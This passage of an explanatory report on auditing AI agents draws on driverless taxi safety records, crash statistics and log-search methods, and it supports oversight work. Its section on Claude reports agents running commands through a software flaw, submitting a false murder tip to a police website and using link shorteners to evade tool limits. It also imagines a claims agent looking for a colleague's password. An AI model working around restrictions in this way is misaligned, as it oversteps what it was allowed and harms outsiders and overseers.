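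| It will do the same in claims nobody foresaw | In experiments, explained principles carried over to new kinds of situation | The researchers had foreseen those situations |
| If it doesn't, the harm will be small | The payment system enforces the limit, and a person handles referrals promptly | Many customers send similar claims at once, or nobody opens the referrals |

Evidence from internals and training can favour one explanation over another even when both fit every test result. Suppose the auditor gives even odds to two explanations, that the agent considers the policy's purpose and that it looks for the nearest heading. If the training record is three times as likely under the first explanation, and the result of the intervention four times as likely, the odds become twelve to one in its favour, a probability of about 92%. This assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent. If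 both rest on the developer's mistaken idea of what considering a policy's purpose involves, the second adds little, and the probability should be closer to 75% or 80%.

The argument is weakest at the step from foreseen to unforeseen claims. The 92% comes from comparing only the two explanations the auditor thought of. The agent might consider the policy's purpose in every invented claim but fall back on the nearest heading when a letter is long and technical, and the auditor would have to suspect this before testing for it. It might also understand the purpose and still decide badly, because the people who wrote the policy never considered who should pay when a company switches off its customers' locks. The spending limit would cap each payment even if the auditor had misunderstood how the agent makes decisions.

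## Records of agents in use

Once the claims agent has worked for a year, its records will include situations that no examiner invented, and an auditor can see what the agent did in them. Driverless taxis have already produced a large public record of this kind, which shows how much an auditor can learn from such a record and how much it costs to compile.

### The miles needed to match human drivers

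Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. Their best-known figure comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, it starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and assumes that the driverless cars have no fatal crash at all. For 95% confidence, the distance is

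−ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years to drive the required 275 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate a death rate close to that of human drivers with an error of at most 20%, a researcher would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

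Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate a vehicle's safety before release by test-driving alone. Lorenzo Strigini, in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that their calculation assumes neither the car nor its use changes while the miles accumulate. In practice both change, because developers update their software often and expand into new cities.

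### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
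| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo takes its own crashes from reports it must file under federal rules, and human drivers' crashes from police records. The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on the types of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and shows a reduction of 82%.

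Waymo vehicles had about three crashes with serious injuries, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Even allowing for chance in so small a number, the reduction is probably at least 85%.

Waymo produced this analysis itself, though it publishes the data and bases its methods on peer-reviewed papers. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with careful, sober ones. It also includes older cars with fewer safety features. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for the newest human-driven cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo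 had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would barely reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

Waymo's main comparison combines all its software versions, which increases the number of miles but makes the result an average over several agents. Only the latest of these is likely to be carrying passengers. The cars can also request help from a person in confusing situations, so the record covers the cars and their human assistants together.

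### What the average leaves out

The reduction varied widely by type of crash. Compared with the benchmark, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

An average crash rate is less informative about rare situations. Waymo argues that its cars could not have such low crash rates if they couldn't handle many of the challenges that people face in a lifetime of driving. This argument is persuasive for challenges that recur. A situation that arises once in a million miles has probably come up about 270 times in Waymo's record. But suppose the cars would cause a serious injury every time they met some situation that arises once in 100 million miles. That would add about three serious crashes to the existing three, and the reduction would fall only from 95% to about 90%. If the situation arises once in a billion miles, there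 is about a 76% chance that the cars haven't met it yet.

An auditor can at least use a record to estimate how often new kinds of situation will turn up. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing. To apply it, the auditor sorts the observations into kinds, then divides the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the total number of observations. The result estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet on record.

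Suppose the insurer has records of 100,000 claims, and 40 kinds of claim appear only once. The chance that the next claim is of a new kind is about 40/100,000, or one in 2,500. In a year with 10,000 claims, the insurer should expect about four such claims. This estimate depends on how finely the auditor sorts the claims and on next year's claims coming from the same source as before. It doesn't predict how the agent will handle the new kinds of claim, so the auditor still needs to look at what agents have done in such cases.

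### Three failures on the road

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California had examined and licensed Cruise's cars, and less than two months before the collision it had allowed the company to run paid rides around the clock. After the collision, the car pulled over with a person underneath it. According to Cruise's recall report to the federal road safety regulator, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car moved when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, because a stationary car endangers other traffic.

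Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after such a collision. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

Cruise estimated in the recall report that the fault could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. Over that distance, the fault would have had a 5% to 39% chance of causing such a collision, so a clean record up to the day before would have been weak evidence that the fault was absent. A tester who had thought of a trapped pedestrian could have checked for the fault in a simulator within hours.

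Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 after some of its cars had run into chains, gates and similar barriers. The company told the regulator that it knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo's cars had by then driven tens of millions of miles and could evidently avoid most obstacles, but this did not guarantee that they would recognise a thin chain across a driveway as solid. Any designer could have listed such barriers, but some were apparently unlike what the software had learned to treat as an obstacle.

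The regulator opened an investigation in May 2024, and Waymo began releasing a software update that November, so the recall recorded a repair Waymo had already made. Waymo's comparison of injury crashes leaves out the 16 collisions because nobody was hurt. An auditor who looked only at injuries would have missed the fault, even though evidence of it had been accumulating for more than two years.

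The third failure involved a familiar problem on a larger scale. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later explained that it had designed the cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes sent a request for confirmation to a remote worker. This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many sent requests at once that some had to wait for an answer.

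Invented figures can show how quickly such a queue grows. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 40, then after half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take another half hour to reach the front. Each car follows a cautious rule that would work well if no other cars were asking for help. Testing one car at one dark junction could never reveal the problem, because the novelty was the number of cars in difficulty at the same time.

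Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with more confidence, and would revise its emergency procedures. Its crash statistics would include any collision with one of its stopped cars, but not the delay when a stopped car held up a bus or an ambulance.

### Claude on real websites

Records of language-model agents are less orderly, because there is no equivalent of a mile and no agreed list of outcomes that count as crashes. Much of the public evidence consists of incidents that the developers describe themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts such incidents into four categories:

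- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction on data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The agents that cancelled a flight and then found they couldn't rebook it had a similar weakness. If the claims agent were locked out of a customer's file, it might persist by looking for a colleague's password.

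The incident that attracted most attention occurred on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was following a harmless instruction to work through randomly selected web pages, inventing an example task for each and carrying it out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the page's form and said it might have information about a case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

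Choosing pages at random is a good way to give an agent situations that no designer has foreseen, such as a murder inquiry. The pages were live, however, so the agent's mistakes affected real organisations. Completing a form is a reasonable exercise on most websites, but Claude had to recognise that on the murder inquiry's page it would amount to false evidence.

The police learned of the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude sent it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the department's anger at the delay. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those weeks pursuing it.

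Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company also cut off web access in all its internal tests and introduced a new blocker. Cutting off web access protects outsiders, but it also removes a source of situations that nobody has invented. Copies of real websites would restore part of that variety without endangering outsiders, though an agent might recognise them as copies.

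To estimate how often Claude does such things, an auditor would need to know how many tasks the agents attempted and what share of the bad outcomes somebody noticed.

### Searching the logs

An agent's log can record every message, tool call and result, which is far more than an employer knows about a human claims handler's day. But the few records that matter are hard to find.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The automated search that assembled these transcripts had missed some others with internet access, and one of those was later found to contain a fourth incident, from January 2026.

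Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Finding known incidents again is a useful check on a search, but four is a small number. A search that finds only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. The search was also designed for a kind of incident that Anthropic already understood. An auditor who searches the claims agent's log for unauthorised payments won't find the family whose claim the agent politely but wrongly refused. The auditor should also read a random sample of ordinary records and contact some customers who never complained.

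### Aiming tests where the logs are thin

Even a perfect search of an agent's records can cover only the situations the agent met. This matters most when an insurer replaces one agent with another, because an agent's decisions affect which situations it meets next. The old agent referred every claim that fitted no heading. The new one pays for urgent needs first, so it will face missing hotel receipts, customers who ask for a fourth night, and locksmiths who want payment in advance. Even a long log from the old agent may contain almost no such cases.

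Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, propose supplementing the log with a limited number of test runs, called probes. The auditor directs the probes towards situations that the new agent will often enter and the old one rarely did. Let d(s, a) be the share of the new agent's time that it spends in situation s taking action a, with earlier steps counting for more. Let q(s, a) be the corresponding share in the log and the probes combined. The mismatch between them is

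Ψ = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a),

where the sum runs over every combination of situation and action. It equals 1 if the data match the new agent's behaviour exactly. If the new agent will enter a situation that the data hardly cover, q is close to zero and the mismatch becomes very large. Under certain conditions, Li and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the auditor's estimate is at most a constant times Ψ/n, where n is the number of runs.

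Suppose there are only two situations, with one possible action in each. In the first, the agent settles a routine claim. In the second, it manages an urgent payment on an unlisted claim. The old agent spent 99% of its time in the first and 1% in the second, and the new one will spend 80% and 20%. With the log alone, the mismatch is

0.8²/0.99 + 0.2²/0.01 = 0.65 + 4.00 = 4.65.

To estimate the new agent's performance, the auditor has to count each logged urgent payment twenty times, since 20% is twenty times 1%. A few unusual cases could therefore distort the estimate.

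Now suppose the auditor has 900 logged runs and can afford 100 probes. If all the probes involve urgent payments, those payments make up 10.9% of the combined data, and the mismatch falls to

0.8²/0.891 + 0.2²/0.109 = 0.72 + 0.37 = 1.09.

If the auditor lets the new agent work normally for 100 runs, the mismatch falls only to about 2.04, because most of those runs will be routine. Another 100 runs of the old agent would leave the mismatch at 4.65.

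An auditor can't always place an agent in the situation of interest. A test car, for example, has to drive to a junction before it can turn there. Li and colleagues therefore allow only probes that could occur given how the world responds to each action. They run the probes in three rounds and use each round's results to improve their estimate of where the new agent will go.

The test of the method used traffic recordings from Waymo, replayed in a simulator. The log came from human drivers, and the new agent was a learned driving program. Its score was a penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object. The table gives the typical error in the estimated score, multiplied by 100, over 50 repetitions.

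| Logged runs | Probes | Log only | Partly random probes | New agent driving normally | Targeted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.82 | 3.57 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 2.51 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 2.88 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

With 1,000 logged runs and 50 probes, targeting the probes reduced the error by about 70% compared with using the log alone. Its advantage over letting the new agent drive normally nearly disappeared with 200 probes. With only 500 logged runs, normal driving did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Targeting is most useful when only a few probes can be run.

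The method estimates average performance, and Li and colleagues leave rare bad outcomes to future work. An auditor could use it to learn whether the new claims agent handles urgent payments well on average, but might still miss the one payment in a thousand that goes badly wrong. The auditor also needs a description of the situations and a way to predict which ones the new agent will enter. Even then, the agent may meet an unforeseen situation during a probe meant for something else.

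### Near misses and missing reports

An auditor can learn from experience before harm occurs. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report dangerous moments, including those that ended safely, to a confidential system run by NASA. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they reveal a problem sooner. Waymo's 16 collisions with gates and chains also revealed a problem early, because federal rules require companies to report even minor contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour.

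For the claims agent, near misses would include a payment that the £500 limit stopped, a referral that a handler picked up just before a deadline, and a decision that the agent itself reversed. A monitoring program can record the stopped payments automatically, but people have to report the others, and they will report fewer if they expect blame.

The ratio of near misses to serious errors in familiar cases may not hold in unfamiliar ones, because the safeguard that usually turns an error into a near miss may fail too. This happened when the San Francisco power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff. If an insurer has seen 100 near misses for every serious error, 50 near misses in a month suggest a roughly even chance of a serious error, but only if that month's cases resemble the ones the ratio came from.

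Published incidents are also a biased sample. Suppose one company's agents cause ten incidents, and it finds and publishes nine. Another company's agents cause 50, but it looks less carefully and publishes five. The second company appears safer, although its agents caused five times as many incidents. Anthropic's count of unauthorised access incidents rose from three to four because it searched more widely, not because Claude had become more dangerous. Auditors comparing companies should ask how each one searched and how many runs it checked.

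Some companies hide what they find. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report about the San Francisco crash, omitting that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Failed services also disappear from later statistics. An assessment of driverless taxis in 2026 that covered only the companies still operating would leave out Cruise, whose record might have made the technology look less safe.

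### The price of learning after harm

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) makes a serious argument for accepting some harm in order to learn. If companies put driverless cars on the road early, the cars might become as good as the average human driver sooner, and could then save more lives overall. The essay also warns that one bad crash could cause a public backlash severe enough to stop the industry. The people harmed by early mistakes may not be the ones who benefit later, and the pedestrian in San Francisco had not chosen to ride in a driverless car.

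Learning from use is easier to justify when mistakes are small, visible and reversible. If the claims agent wrongly refuses a hotel bill, the insurer can apologise and pay it the next morning, but only if somebody notices. A bankrupt lock maker has many customers, and every copy of the agent will probably make the same mistake with each of their claims. If one such claim arrived each day and the insurer took 81 days to discover the error, as long as the Philadelphia police waited to hear of the false tip, 81 families would be wrongly refused. A weekly review of unusual refusals would limit the number to about seven.
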